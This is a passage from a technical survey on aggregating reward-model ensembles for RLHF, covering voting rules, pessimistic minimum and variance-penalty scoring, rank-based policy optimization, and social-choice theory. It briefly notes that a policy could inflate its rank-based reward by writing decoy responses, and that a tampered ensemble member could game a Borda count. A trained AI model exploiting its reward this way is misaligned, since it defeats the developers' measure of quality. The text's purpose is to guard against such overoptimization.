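The Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the pool. Let two more responses, E and F, join A, B and C. Both are short, and both are worse than C. The three models score E at −2.5, 1.5 and −0.5, and F at −2.7, 1.3 and −0.7. The points are now:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
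| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

B wins, although no score for A or B has changed. When a model ranks one response above another, the higher response leads by 1 point plus 1 for each response ranked between them. Models 1 and 3 rank nothing between A and B, so each gives A a lead of 1. Model 2's bias raises E and F above A but not above B, so model 2 gives B a lead of 3. A third response like E and F would bring the totals for A, B and C to 10, 12 and 11, putting A behind C as well.

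The Borda count therefore in effect measures the gap between two responses by how many others in the pool are ranked between them. This can produce odd results, such as a weaker bias doing more harm. In the original pool of three, suppose model 2's length coefficient is −0.7 instead of −1. Model 2 then places C between B and A, and A and B tie with 4 points each. By Arrow's theorem, no rule that uses only rankings can rule out such effects without giving up some other basic requirement.

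B wins the pool of five by ranking second with every model. Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, and they note the classic criticism that this can reward blandness. In an ensemble of reward models, whether this is a fault depends on why the models disagree. Here they disagree about A only because model 2 penalises length, so choosing B as the compromise is a mistake.

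E and F are also nearly the same response. Without F, A and B would have tied at 6 points, so the near-copy decides the result. Halpern and colleagues consider near-duplicates a natural problem for language models, whose samples often contain several wordings of one answer. For the related problem in training reward models, they describe a correction that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Near-copies then share roughly the weight of one response. If E and F each count as half a response, A and B tie at 6 points again. The developer has to choose the measure of similarity that the correction uses.

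In best-of-n and group-based training, the language model being scored also writes the pool of responses. If it could coordinate its samples, it could add decoys like E and F to make B win. Samples are normally independent, which prevents this, but training changes how often each kind of response appears. If the language model starts to write more short, weak responses, then B, and eventually C, will earn more reward than A in groups that contain them. Ranks within a group also don't show overall progress, because the reward models give the same total number of points however good the responses are.

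A fixed reference sample from the starting model, as in *InfAlign*, prevents this. A's percentile then depends only on its own scores and the reference responses, so new decoys have no effect. Decoys that the starting model already wrote often will still distort the result. The reward also stops distinguishing between a policy's responses once they all score higher than all 100 reference responses, because each then gets the maximum of 1.

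### Picking a winner and training a policy

Best-of-n only picks the top response, so Borda points work as well as any other scores that put the responses in the same order. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores, which determine how far training shifts the odds between two responses. Doubling every gap therefore changes the trained policy, even though the order stays the same.

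The size of the gaps also affects how fast a policy improves in training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the time needed for a given improvement in true reward is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward model's scores over the responses the policy is likely to write. A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. Because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, a reward model that orders every pair correctly but gives likely responses almost identical scores can train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one.

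A developer who trains on ranks therefore has to choose the gaps. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, space them evenly. Their method, group ordinal policy optimization, replaces GRPO's z-scores with

advantage of y = 2 − 4 × (ρ(y) − 1) / (G − 1),

where G is the number of responses in the group. The best response gets 2 and the worst gets −2. In a group of eight, neighbouring responses differ by 0.57, whether their scores differ by 0.01 or by 10. Choi and colleagues argue that this suits reward models because they learn from comparisons, which makes their ordering more reliable than the size of their gaps.

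GOPO uses one reward model, but it extends easily to an ensemble. Averaging the advantages from k models gives

average advantage = −2 + 4 × Borda share.

The averages for A, B and C are 0.67, 0 and −0.67. When the models rank the responses in exactly opposite orders, every response gets an average advantage of zero, so disagreement weakens the training signal.

Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO by training Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarize, chat and follow instructions. GPT-5 judged the summaries and chat replies. After equal numbers of training steps, the 8-billion-parameter GOPO model won 52% to 61% of the summarization comparisons and 46% to 59% of the chat comparisons. On both tasks, GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half as many steps. Some of this speed may come from larger updates. In a group of eight, the mean squared advantage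 is 1.71 for GOPO and 1 for GRPO, and Choi and colleagues note that GOPO moves away from the starting model faster. A comparison after equal numbers of steps is therefore not a comparison at equal KL divergence.

In mathematics, the benefit depended on the reward. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a simple correctness check or a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution. The average accuracies over seven benchmarks, from a single run of each method, were:

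| Reward | GRPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 36.4% | 37.1% |
| Correctness check | 37.4% | 36.0% |

Ranks helped slightly with the learned reward model, whose score gaps are hard to interpret, and hurt with the correctness check, which gives most responses the same score. If the algorithm arbitrarily orders eight responses with equal scores, their advantages range from 2 to −2. Pronesti and colleagues avoid this by giving tied responses their mean rank, so all eight get an advantage of zero.

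Ranking by the reward model alone can also give a wrong answer the highest advantage. Pronesti and colleagues' G3PO ranks responses by correctness first and uses the process reward model only to order responses with the same verdict. In their six-response example, the wrong answer with the best process score has an advantage of 2 under GOPO and −0.4 under G3PO. On the seven benchmarks, G3PO averaged 42.1%, compared with 39.5% for the best weighted sum of the two rewards. G3PO combines the two rankings without adding them, but it works only where one signal should have absolute priority.

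Balashankar and colleagues use uneven gaps, chosen to suit how people will use the trained model. If users will see the best of several samples, the method replaces each percentile u with exp(tu), where t is positive, which widens the gaps near the top. With t = 10, this raised the win rate of best-of-4 by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summarization over the strongest competing method. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) instead uses a small ranking model to order several answers directly, so answers that all pass or all fail a correctness check can still receive different rewards.

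### One Bradley-Terry model already counts votes

A single reward model can also implicitly compute a Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that when a Bradley-Terry model is trained on comparisons from people who want different things, and has no information about who made each choice, it orders responses by their Borda score. Here, that score is the chance that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative.

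Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, and let σ(t) again be the share that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for a score gap of t. At the lowest training loss, a tiny change to r(y) makes no difference to the loss. This requires that

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z).

The right side is the Borda score of y. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

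The proof assumes that training finds the true share of people on each side of every comparison and can set each response's score freely. The random alternatives in the Borda score must also come from the same mix of responses as the training comparisons, so a reward model's ranking depends on the pool, as the Borda count's does. Real reward models meet these conditions only approximately. Their data are limited, and all their scores depend on the same parameters, so changing one score also changes others. Some developers also replace each split vote with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win.

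Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the loss of intensity with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from this information, and the other 20% gain 10. The average user gains 1.2, so the information is worth including. But only 20% of users would choose the answer that includes it, and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model scores that answer 1.39 lower than the one without it.

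The Bradley-Terry order matches the order of average values if people's deviations from the average are independent between responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover the order of average values in every case from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

They also tested reward models on a data set in which half of the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half harmlessness. The test used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for one trained on both. The combined model had no way to rule out an answer for being harmful, so an answer's helpfulness could make up for the harm.

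Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score in this theorem equals its percentile in each person's own ordering, averaged over people. An ensemble's Borda count has the same form, with reward models in place of people, so using it to combine Bradley-Terry models applies Borda a second time.

Combining rankings from separate groups can produce a different winner from pooling everyone's preferences. Suppose we train a separate reward model on the preferences of each of three equally large groups. In two of the groups, 51% of people prefer P to Q, and in the third only 10% do. Across all three groups, 37% prefer P, so a single reward model trained on everyone would score Q higher. But two of the three separate models rank P higher, so P wins the Borda count. The mean-score rule picks Q, because P's score minus Q's is 0.04, 0.04 and −2.20 in the three models, which averages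 −0.71. The gaps between Bradley-Terry scores reflect the vote shares in this example, and a ranking discards that information. In general, though, the gaps may be unreliable, as Choi and colleagues argue.

A hidden Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants an answer to win can help it by ranking its strongest rival last. Reward models have no such motive, but someone who tampers with one model in an ensemble could use the same trick.

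### Whether ranks from different models can be added

Afrin and Shihab object that converting scores to ranks does not by itself justify adding the ranks across models. Moving from second place to first may reflect a large improvement in quality under one model and noise under another. Percentiles have the same weakness. They are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for every reward model, so a model that scores responses at random has as much weight as an excellent one.

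For such cases, Afrin and Shihab suggest using the separate calibration data for isotonic calibration, which fits a non-decreasing curve that maps each model's scores to a measured target such as quality. The curve for a random scorer would be almost flat, so that model would barely affect the sum. For an informative model, the curve would restore the gaps that ranks discard.

Borda points do have a common unit, because each point means that one model ranked one response above one other. Counting these judgments doesn't require every step in a ranking to represent the same difference in quality. In a large pool, the Borda share is the chance that a randomly chosen model ranks the response above a randomly chosen alternative. It measures support among the models, and is a good guide to quality only if most of the models are informative and their errors don't favour the same responses.

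The choice therefore depends on whether the developer has enough outside data to fit a reliable calibration curve for each model. If so, calibration uses information that ranks discard. Without that data, adding raw scores or z-scores gives each model an unchecked weight, as averaging ranks does, and a single extreme score can distort the result more.

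## Taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement

When a developer averages scores or ranks, a high mark from one model can make up for low marks from the others. Two more cautious rules limit this. The lowest-score rule ranks responses by L(y), the lowest score any model gives response y. The variance penalty ranks them by the mean of the models' scores minus λ times their variance.

Coste and colleagues argue that the lowest score cannot exceed a response's true quality as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. They penalise variance because wide disagreement may mean that one faulty model is giving a bad response a high score, so a high mean deserves less trust.

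The argument for the lowest score leads to a guarantee about the winner. Call the winner w and the best response in the pool y*. If at least one model does not overrate w, then

quality(w) ≥ L(w) ≥ L(y*).

The first inequality is the assumption, and the second holds because w was chosen for having the highest L. Choosing w instead of y* therefore loses at most quality(y*) − L(y*), the amount by which the lowest score falls below the quality of the best response. Inflated scores from other models do no harm, however large.

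Here are both rules applied to the invented case, with λ set to 0.5, the value that worked best in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments:

| Response | Scores | Lowest | Mean | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1, 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1.5, 2.5, 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.67 | −0.83 |
| X | 12, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 | 32 | −12 |
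| D | 5.5, 5.5, 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |

Both rules reject X, which has the highest mean in a pool with A, B and C. A higher score from model 1 would not help X. Taking the lowest score would still give X 0. Under the variance penalty, if model 1 scores X at s and the others score it at 0, the combined score is s/3 − 2λs²/9, which never exceeds 1/(8λ). When λ is 0.5, this maximum is 0.25, and the combined score falls once s passes 1.5. Neither rule rejects D, because the models agree on its score.

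### The price of caution

Both rules also pick B over A, the best response in the pool, because model 2 underrates A by 2. The guarantee allows a loss of up to 2 here, and the actual loss is 1.

The length biases of models 1 and 2 cancel in the mean, but these rules turn them into a new bias. For any response that follows the example's formula and is not a list,

lowest score = quality − |length|,

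penalised score = quality − λ × (2/3) × length².

Although length does not affect the ensemble's average score, the combined score now falls when a response is unusually long or short, so B, whose length is typical, wins.

With the variance penalty, the developer can reduce this problem by choosing a smaller constant. A and B tie when 3 − 2.67λ = 2, which gives λ = 0.375, and A wins below that. X beats A only if λ is below 0.034, and once λ passes about 0.044, no score from model 1 can make X win. Any constant between 0.044 and 0.375 therefore rejects X and still picks A. A developer who doesn't know the true qualities can't calculate this range and has to find a good constant by testing. The range also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the means but quadruples the variances, so the upper limit would halve to about 0.19.

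The lowest-score rule has no constant to tune. Coste and colleagues consider this a major advantage, but they also warn that the rule can reduce performance because it is conservative.

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a multiple γ of the standard deviation instead of the variance. The right γ doesn't depend on the unit, because doubling every score doubles both the mean and the standard deviation. But the protection against X is weaker. If model 1 scores X at s and the other two score it at 0, the combined score is s(1 − 1.41γ)/3, which grows without limit as s increases unless γ is at least 0.71. A loses to B once γ passes 0.61, so no γ both keeps A ahead of B and limits X's combined score. With ensembles of three, Zhang and colleagues found that this penalty performed about as well as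 the plain mean.

### Zero points, units and ensemble size

Under the lowest-score rule, an arbitrary zero point can let one model determine the whole decision. If we subtract 10 from all of model 1's scores, model 1 gives every response its lowest score, so the rule copies model 1's ranking and picks A. If we subtract 10 from model 2's scores instead, the rule copies model 2's ranking and picks C, the worst response. The variance penalty with λ at 0.5 also picks A after the first shift and C after the second.

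*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. It adopts Eisenstein and colleagues' remedy of centring the scores during training and calls it a crucial step that developers often overlook.

The models' scores need a common unit as well as a common zero. Multiplying model 2's scores by 20 turns them into 20, 40 and 50. Model 2 then never gives the lowest score, so it no longer affects the result and A wins. If its scores were negative, the same factor would make them the lowest almost every time. A large scale factor can therefore remove a model's influence or make its scores decide almost every result, depending on whether those scores are positive or negative.

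The lowest score also depends on how many models there are. Adding a model can never raise it, and usually lowers it most for responses on which the models disagree. If the scores for a response follow a normal curve with standard deviation s, the lowest of three is on average 0.85s below the mean, the lowest of ten 1.54s below, and the lowest of a hundred 2.51s below. Suppose one response has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a second has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With three models, the lowest score averages 1.73 for the first response and 1.58 for the second. With ten, the averages fall to 0.69 and 1.23, so the second response now scores higher despite its lower mean.

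Adding models also makes it more likely that one will score a good response far too low. If each model independently does this to 2% of good responses, taking the lowest score wrongly rejects about 10% of them with five models and about 64% with fifty. The variance penalty doesn't become steadily stricter, because the variance settles near a fixed value as the ensemble grows.

### One formula behind three rules

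*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the mean, the lowest score and the variance penalty from a single formula. It replaces a response's single score with a probability distribution p over its possible rewards. For an ensemble, p can give each model's score equal probability.

They then imagine an adversary who wants the expected reward to be low. The adversary can replace p with any other distribution Q, but pays b times the KL divergence of Q from p. The response's effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

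effective reward = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + b × KL(Q‖p) },

where E_Q[r] is the average reward under Q. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(r) to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives

Q(r) proportional to p(r) × exp(−r/b).

The adversary's best choice thus moves probability towards low rewards. For this Q,

log[Q(r)/p(r)] = −r/b − log E_p[exp(−r/b)].

Averaging this under Q and multiplying by b gives the adversary's cost, −E_Q[r] − b log E_p[exp(−r/b)]. Adding E_Q[r] cancels the first term and leaves

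effective reward = −b log E_p[exp(−r/b)].

With k equally trusted models, E_p is the average over their scores. If b is very large, the adversary can't afford to change p, and the effective reward is the mean. As b approaches zero, changes become free, so the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score. The effective reward is never more than b × log k above the lowest score. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−r/b) is exp(−μ/b + σ²/(2b²)), so the effective reward is

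μ − σ²/(2b).

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2b).

Applied directly to the three models' scores, the formula gives:

| b | A | B | C | X | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 2 | −1.39 | 0.04 | B |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2 | −0.54 | 0.41 | B |
| 5 | 2.74 | 2 | 0.24 | 1.81 | A |
| 100 | 2.99 | 2 | 0.49 | 3.84 | X |

The formula behaves like the lowest-score rule when b is small and like the mean when b is large. A wins for any b between about 1.07 and 12.7.

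The derivation does not determine the value of b. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set it equal to β, the weight of the KL penalty in training, although they say the two need not match. Then λ = 1/(2β), and the developer does not have to tune it. But Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 in several of their PPO runs. That weight would make λ 50, a hundred times their best value for best-of-n. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may be making up for badly calibrated variances. Setting b equal to β by default is risky until developers can calibrate the variances.

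Uncertainty alone is not a reason to lower a score either. Hahami and colleagues also derive an effective reward without an adversary, by treating the KL-penalized objective as Bayesian inference. The result, b log E_p[exp(r/b)], raises the score of uncertain responses and gives X a score of 10.9 when b is 1. The case for caution is that training actively searches for responses with inflated scores, a danger that the imaginary adversary represents.

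### Penalised scores below every model's score

With b at 1, the exact formula gives X an effective reward of 0.41, but the corresponding variance penalty gives it −12, even though no model scored X below 0. The difference comes from assuming a normal distribution. A normal curve with X's mean of 4 and variance of 32 includes rewards far below zero, and the adversary can move the whole curve down to a mean of −28, which adds a penalty of 16 and gives a total of −12. When p contains only the three actual scores, the adversary can change their weights but can't add a lower score, so the exact formula always stays between the lowest score and the mean.

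The variance also treats surprisingly high and surprisingly low scores alike. X's variance is large because one score is far above the others. Hahami and colleagues write the effective reward as a series whose first three terms are

μ − σ²/(2b) + κ/(6b²),

where κ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. It is positive when the outlying scores are high, so the third term gives back some of the penalty. The variance penalty stops after the second term.

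As a result, the variance penalty can reverse a preference that every model in the ensemble shares. Suppose two models both score P at 1 but score Q at 2 and 10, so both prefer Q. Q has a mean of 6 and a variance of 16, so with λ at 0.5 its penalised score is 6 − 8 = −2. P has no variance, so its score stays at 1 and it ranks above Q. The exact formula with b at 1 scores Q at 2.69 and P at 1, and the lowest-score rule scores them at 2 and 1, so both of these rules choose Q.

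Calculus shows when this can happen. If model i raises its score for a response slightly, the penalised score changes at the rate

[1 − 2λ(rᵢ − m)] / k.

The rate is negative once rᵢ is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. With λ at 0.5 that distance is 1, so if a model scores a response more than 1 above the mean, raising that score further lowers the penalised score. For example, if model 1 lowered its score for A from 5 to 4, A's penalised score would rise from 1.67 to 1.89. A smaller λ makes such reversals rarer, but no positive λ rules them out.

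With k models, the standard-deviation penalty never reverses a preference shared by all the models as long as γ is at most 1/√(k − 1). But if γ is below that value, a single inflated score can raise a response's effective reward without limit. The penalty can therefore respect unanimity and resist one faulty model only when γ equals 1/√(k − 1), which is 0.71 for three models and 0.5 for five. The exact formula avoids this conflict. It rises with every model's score, but if two models score X at 0, model 1 can never raise X's effective reward above 0.41b.

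Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version as the default for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to infer much about the shape of a distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate with five models, since the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. But a single very low score dominates the exact formula when b is small.

### Whether disagreement tracks error

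Penalising disagreement helps only if the models disagree more where their scores are wrong. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this on comparisons of summaries. They trained one reward model on the full set of human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions, so they could calculate each ensemble's error on every comparison exactly.

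The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with 3 models and peaked at 0.36 with 42. At best, disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error. Using disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected their models were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model.

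Later experiments partly support that explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt at intervals during RLHF and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on and the risk of overoptimization grew, especially when the KL penalty was weak. It was also lower between models from different pretraining runs.

Banerjee and colleagues used ten scoring layers with only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. They concluded from four categories of benchmark prompts that the differences between the layers were meaningful and not just noise. This does not establish whether the layers differ most where they are wrong.

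*RewardUQ* comes closer to answering it. The paper compares two kinds of ensemble and two methods that need only one reward model. Each method puts an interval around every score, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. A good method's predictions are confident when right and uncertain when wrong. No method was best throughout. Model size and starting point mattered most, and methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when it had already been fine-tuned as a reward model. Larger models tended to be overconfident. *RewardUQ* tested the methods only on fixed pairs of responses and did not train a language model against any of the scores.

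Error is easier to measure in models that predict physical motion, so research on them shows more clearly how well disagreement tracks error. In *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), an ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with its error when predicting one step ahead in familiar conditions. Disagreement was higher for a prediction from the worst quarter than for one from the rest about 80% of the time. The correlation weakened as the models predicted further ahead. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of a robot simulator, also found that disagreement was useful for ranking errors, but its size did not match the size of the errors at any distance ahead, even one step.

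If reward models behave similarly, this is a problem for the variance penalty, which subtracts disagreement from the reward as though its size were meaningful. Disagreement would be more reliable for choosing which responses people should check, but it would still miss any error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab prove that the models' scores alone cannot reveal such an error.

### A worst-case ensemble without reward models

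Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, apply the lowest-score rule without training separate reward models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on the comparisons themselves. The trained model π still implies a reward for each response,

β × log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + a constant for the prompt,

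where π₀ is the starting model. Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into L separate subsets and trains one language model on each. It then gives every response the lowest reward that any of the L models implies. To put the models on a common zero, PEPO first estimates each model's constant from responses to the same prompt in the other subsets and subtracts it.

Substituting the lowest implied reward into the KL-penalized solution cancels π₀. Apart from the constants, the final probability of a response is then proportional to the lowest probability that any of the L models gives it. PEPO can sample from this distribution by drawing a response from one model and sometimes rejecting it. If that model gives the response a probability of 0.4 and the lowest probability is 0.1, PEPO keeps the response a quarter of the time. When the models share few likely responses, PEPO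 rejects most draws. Barla and colleagues suggest that the system could then reply that it doesn't know. For their larger experiments, they used a faster approximation that combines the models one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

For finite sets of prompts and responses, the amount of data PEPO needs provably depends on how well the data cover the responses of a good policy. Ordinary DPO can need data that cover every response, including ones that no good policy would give. The PEPO result matches the guarantee for the lowest-score rule, where the loss depends on how far the lowest score for the best response falls below its true reward.

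The proof also shows how to choose the number of models, L. If each model independently had a 75% chance of overrating a response, all of them would overrate it 24% of the time with five models and 6% of the time with ten. But each extra model leaves less data for the others, so the best L is the smallest that makes a shared overestimate unlikely enough. For 1,000 prompts with ten possible responses each and a 5% risk of failure, the paper's formula gives 51 models.

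In practice, far fewer models were enough. With three models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, or two based on 7-billion-parameter models, PEPO's win rate levelled off during training, while DPO's rose and then fell. Adding more models made the 7-billion-parameter results worse. At its best, the Llama version won 76.1% of comparisons with its starting model, against 70.7% for the better of two other methods designed to prevent overoptimization.

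### The minimum as fairness

So far we have taken the lowest score to guard against errors in the reward models. But when each reward model represents a group of people, a low score may correctly reflect that the response is bad for that group.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which says that society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible. They choose the policy π that maximizes

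[minimum over groups u of the average reward r_u under π] − β × KL divergence from the starting model.

MaxMin-RLHF takes the minimum of the groups' average scores over all prompts and responses, not the minimum for each response. Suppose two groups score response P at 10 and 0, Q at 0 and 10, and R at 4 and 4. The lowest-score rule picks R. But a policy that gives P half the time and Q half the time earns each group an average of 5, so it scores higher under MaxMin-RLHF, ignoring the KL penalty. A group can therefore do badly on one response if it does well on others.

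To find the groups, the method assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each reward model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeats. During reinforcement learning, each step finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4 to simulate annotators. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices with 71.6% accuracy and the minority's with 42%, worse than guessing. A language model trained with that reward model beat its starting version in 55.1% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's. With MaxMin-RLHF, the figures were 57.5% and 60%. The test used only 50 prompts. The baselines were all single reward models, so the test doesn't show whether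 taking the minimum works better than averaging the two groups' models.

*MPO* (2025), a later paper on combining preferences, points out that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable, and that training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute.

The fairness reading also makes the zero-point problem harder. If one group's reward model has a lower zero than the others, that group always looks worst off, and every update favours it. When the models all estimate the same quality, a developer can try to align their scales using outside measurements of it. Groups with different values have no such shared quality to measure, so the developer has to decide what counts as equally well off.

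The minimum doesn't depend on group size, so 1% of users can have as much influence as the other 99%. An egalitarian may want this, but a utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, would not.

The choice between A and B depends on why model 2 gives long answers low scores. If it represents readers who dislike long answers, B is the egalitarian choice, because it scores 2 for every group while A scores only 1 for those readers. If the low scores are an error, choosing B gives everyone a worse answer.

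## What voting theory says about the choice of rule

Which part of voting theory applies also depends on whether model 2's low scores for long answers are mistakes or reflect what some readers want. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) contrasts two views of voting. In the estimation view, some candidates really are better than others, each vote is a noisy estimate of which ones, and the rule should find the most likely answer. In the compromise view, voters want different things, and the rule should find an outcome that serves them well overall.

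Reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds fit the estimation view, since they all predict the same judgments. Reward models that represent different groups of users fit the compromise view. Many ensembles combine both cases. For example, a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model measure different qualities, but each can also measure its quality inaccurately.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

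The oldest result for the estimation view comes from the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and their errors are independent. Then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If each reward model is right on 70% of comparisons, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time, a vote of five 84%, and a vote of 25 about 98%.

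Independence means that, for a given correct answer, one model's mistake makes another model's mistake no more likely. Copies of one model make all the same mistakes, so 25 copies are still right only 70% of the time. Mistakes that are only partly shared also limit the majority's accuracy. Suppose some feature misleads every model on 20% of comparisons, and the models are independently right on 87.5% of the rest. Each model is still 70% accurate overall, but the majority can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many models vote.

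The theorem also implies that majority voting lowers accuracy when each model is wrong more often than right. If each model is right only 45% of the time on some type of comparison, a majority of three is right 43% of the time, and adding more models lowers this towards zero.

### Voting rules as estimates

A maximum-likelihood estimator chooses the response that makes the observed votes most probable. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) explains that with two responses and equally accurate, independent voters, this is the majority's choice. With more than two responses, the best rule depends on what kinds of mistakes the models make.

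For longer rankings, Condorcet assumed that a voter orders each pair of candidates correctly with probability p, independently of the other pairs. Suppose the votes contain T pairwise judgments in total and a proposed true ranking disagrees with d of them. The probability of the votes is then proportional to

p^(T − d) × (1 − p)^d.

Since p is above one half, this is largest when d is smallest. The Kemeny rule, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959, chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements. Young (1988) showed in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that Condorcet's approach leads to this rule.

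The Borda count is the best estimator under a different assumption. Conitzer and Sandholm suppose that the probability of a vote is proportional to 2 raised to the number of points the vote gives the best candidate. With three responses, a model then ranks the best one first, second or third with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Multiplying the probabilities of independent votes adds the exponents, so the response with the most Borda points is the most likely to be the best.

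The two assumptions can lead to different winners, as when three models rank three responses in the order P, Q, R and two rank them Q, R, P. The ranking P, Q, R disagrees with 4 of the 15 pairwise judgments, fewer than any other ranking, so the Kemeny rule puts P first. But Q has 7 Borda points to P's 6, so under the assumption behind the Borda count, Q is twice as likely as P to be the best.

Even under Condorcet's own assumption, the most likely ranking need not start with the response that is most likely to be the best. Suppose all six rankings were equally likely before the vote. The chance that a response is the best is then the total probability of the two rankings that start with it:

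| Accuracy on each pair | P is best | Q is best | R is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 37% | 1% |
| 55% | 40% | 44% | 16% |

P, Q, R is the most likely single ranking in both rows. But when accuracy is below about 59%, the two rankings that start with Q have a higher combined probability than the two that start with P. This illustrates Young's point that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate of the best candidate than majority votes do.

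The same method applies to scores. Suppose each model's score is the response's true quality q plus an independent error. If the errors follow a normal curve with the same standard deviation s for every model, the probability of the observed scores is proportional to

exp(−[(r₁ − q)² + … + (rₖ − q)²] / (2s²)).

This is largest when q equals the mean score. If errors can only raise a score, and larger errors are exponentially rarer, the probability is instead proportional to

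exp(−[(r₁ − q) + … + (rₖ − q)] / s),

provided that q is no higher than any of the scores. Otherwise it is zero. The expression grows as q rises towards the lowest score, so the lowest score is the best estimate. The median is the best estimate when errors go in both directions and larger ones are exponentially rarer.

Each rule therefore suits a particular belief about how the models err. The lowest-score rule underestimates A because model 2 scores A too low. No model could score A too low if errors only raised scores.

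Some voting rules are not the maximum-likelihood estimator for any pattern of independent, identically distributed errors. One example is the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by their head-to-head majority wins. If two groups of independent votes each make the same ranking most likely, the combined votes must do so too, because the probabilities multiply. Conitzer and Sandholm construct two groups of votes for which the Copeland rule gives the same ranking, but a different candidate wins when they combine the groups.

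If the models' errors are not assumed to be independent, every rule is the best estimator for some pattern of errors. A developer therefore needs some idea of how the errors are related before the estimation view can help them choose a rule.

The two views can also support the same rule. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) proves that a rule maximizes the voters' total utility, for some way of assigning utilities to votes, exactly when it is the maximum-likelihood estimator for some pattern of errors. For the Borda count, the utilities are the points, and powers of 2 turn them into probabilities. But justifying a rule by maximum likelihood requires evidence of how often the models rank responses correctly, while justifying it by utility requires evidence of how much each outcome matters to the people the models represent.

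### Arrow's theorem

In the compromise view there is no correct answer to estimate, so theorists judge a rule by general conditions that it should meet. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three candidates and a finite number of voters (at least two), no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all five of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
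- **Ordering:** the result ranks all the candidates, possibly with ties, and contains no cycles.
- **Unanimity:** if every voter ranks P above Q, the result does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of P and Q in the result depends only on how each voter orders P and Q.
- **No dictator:** there is no voter whose strict preferences always determine the result, whatever the others prefer.

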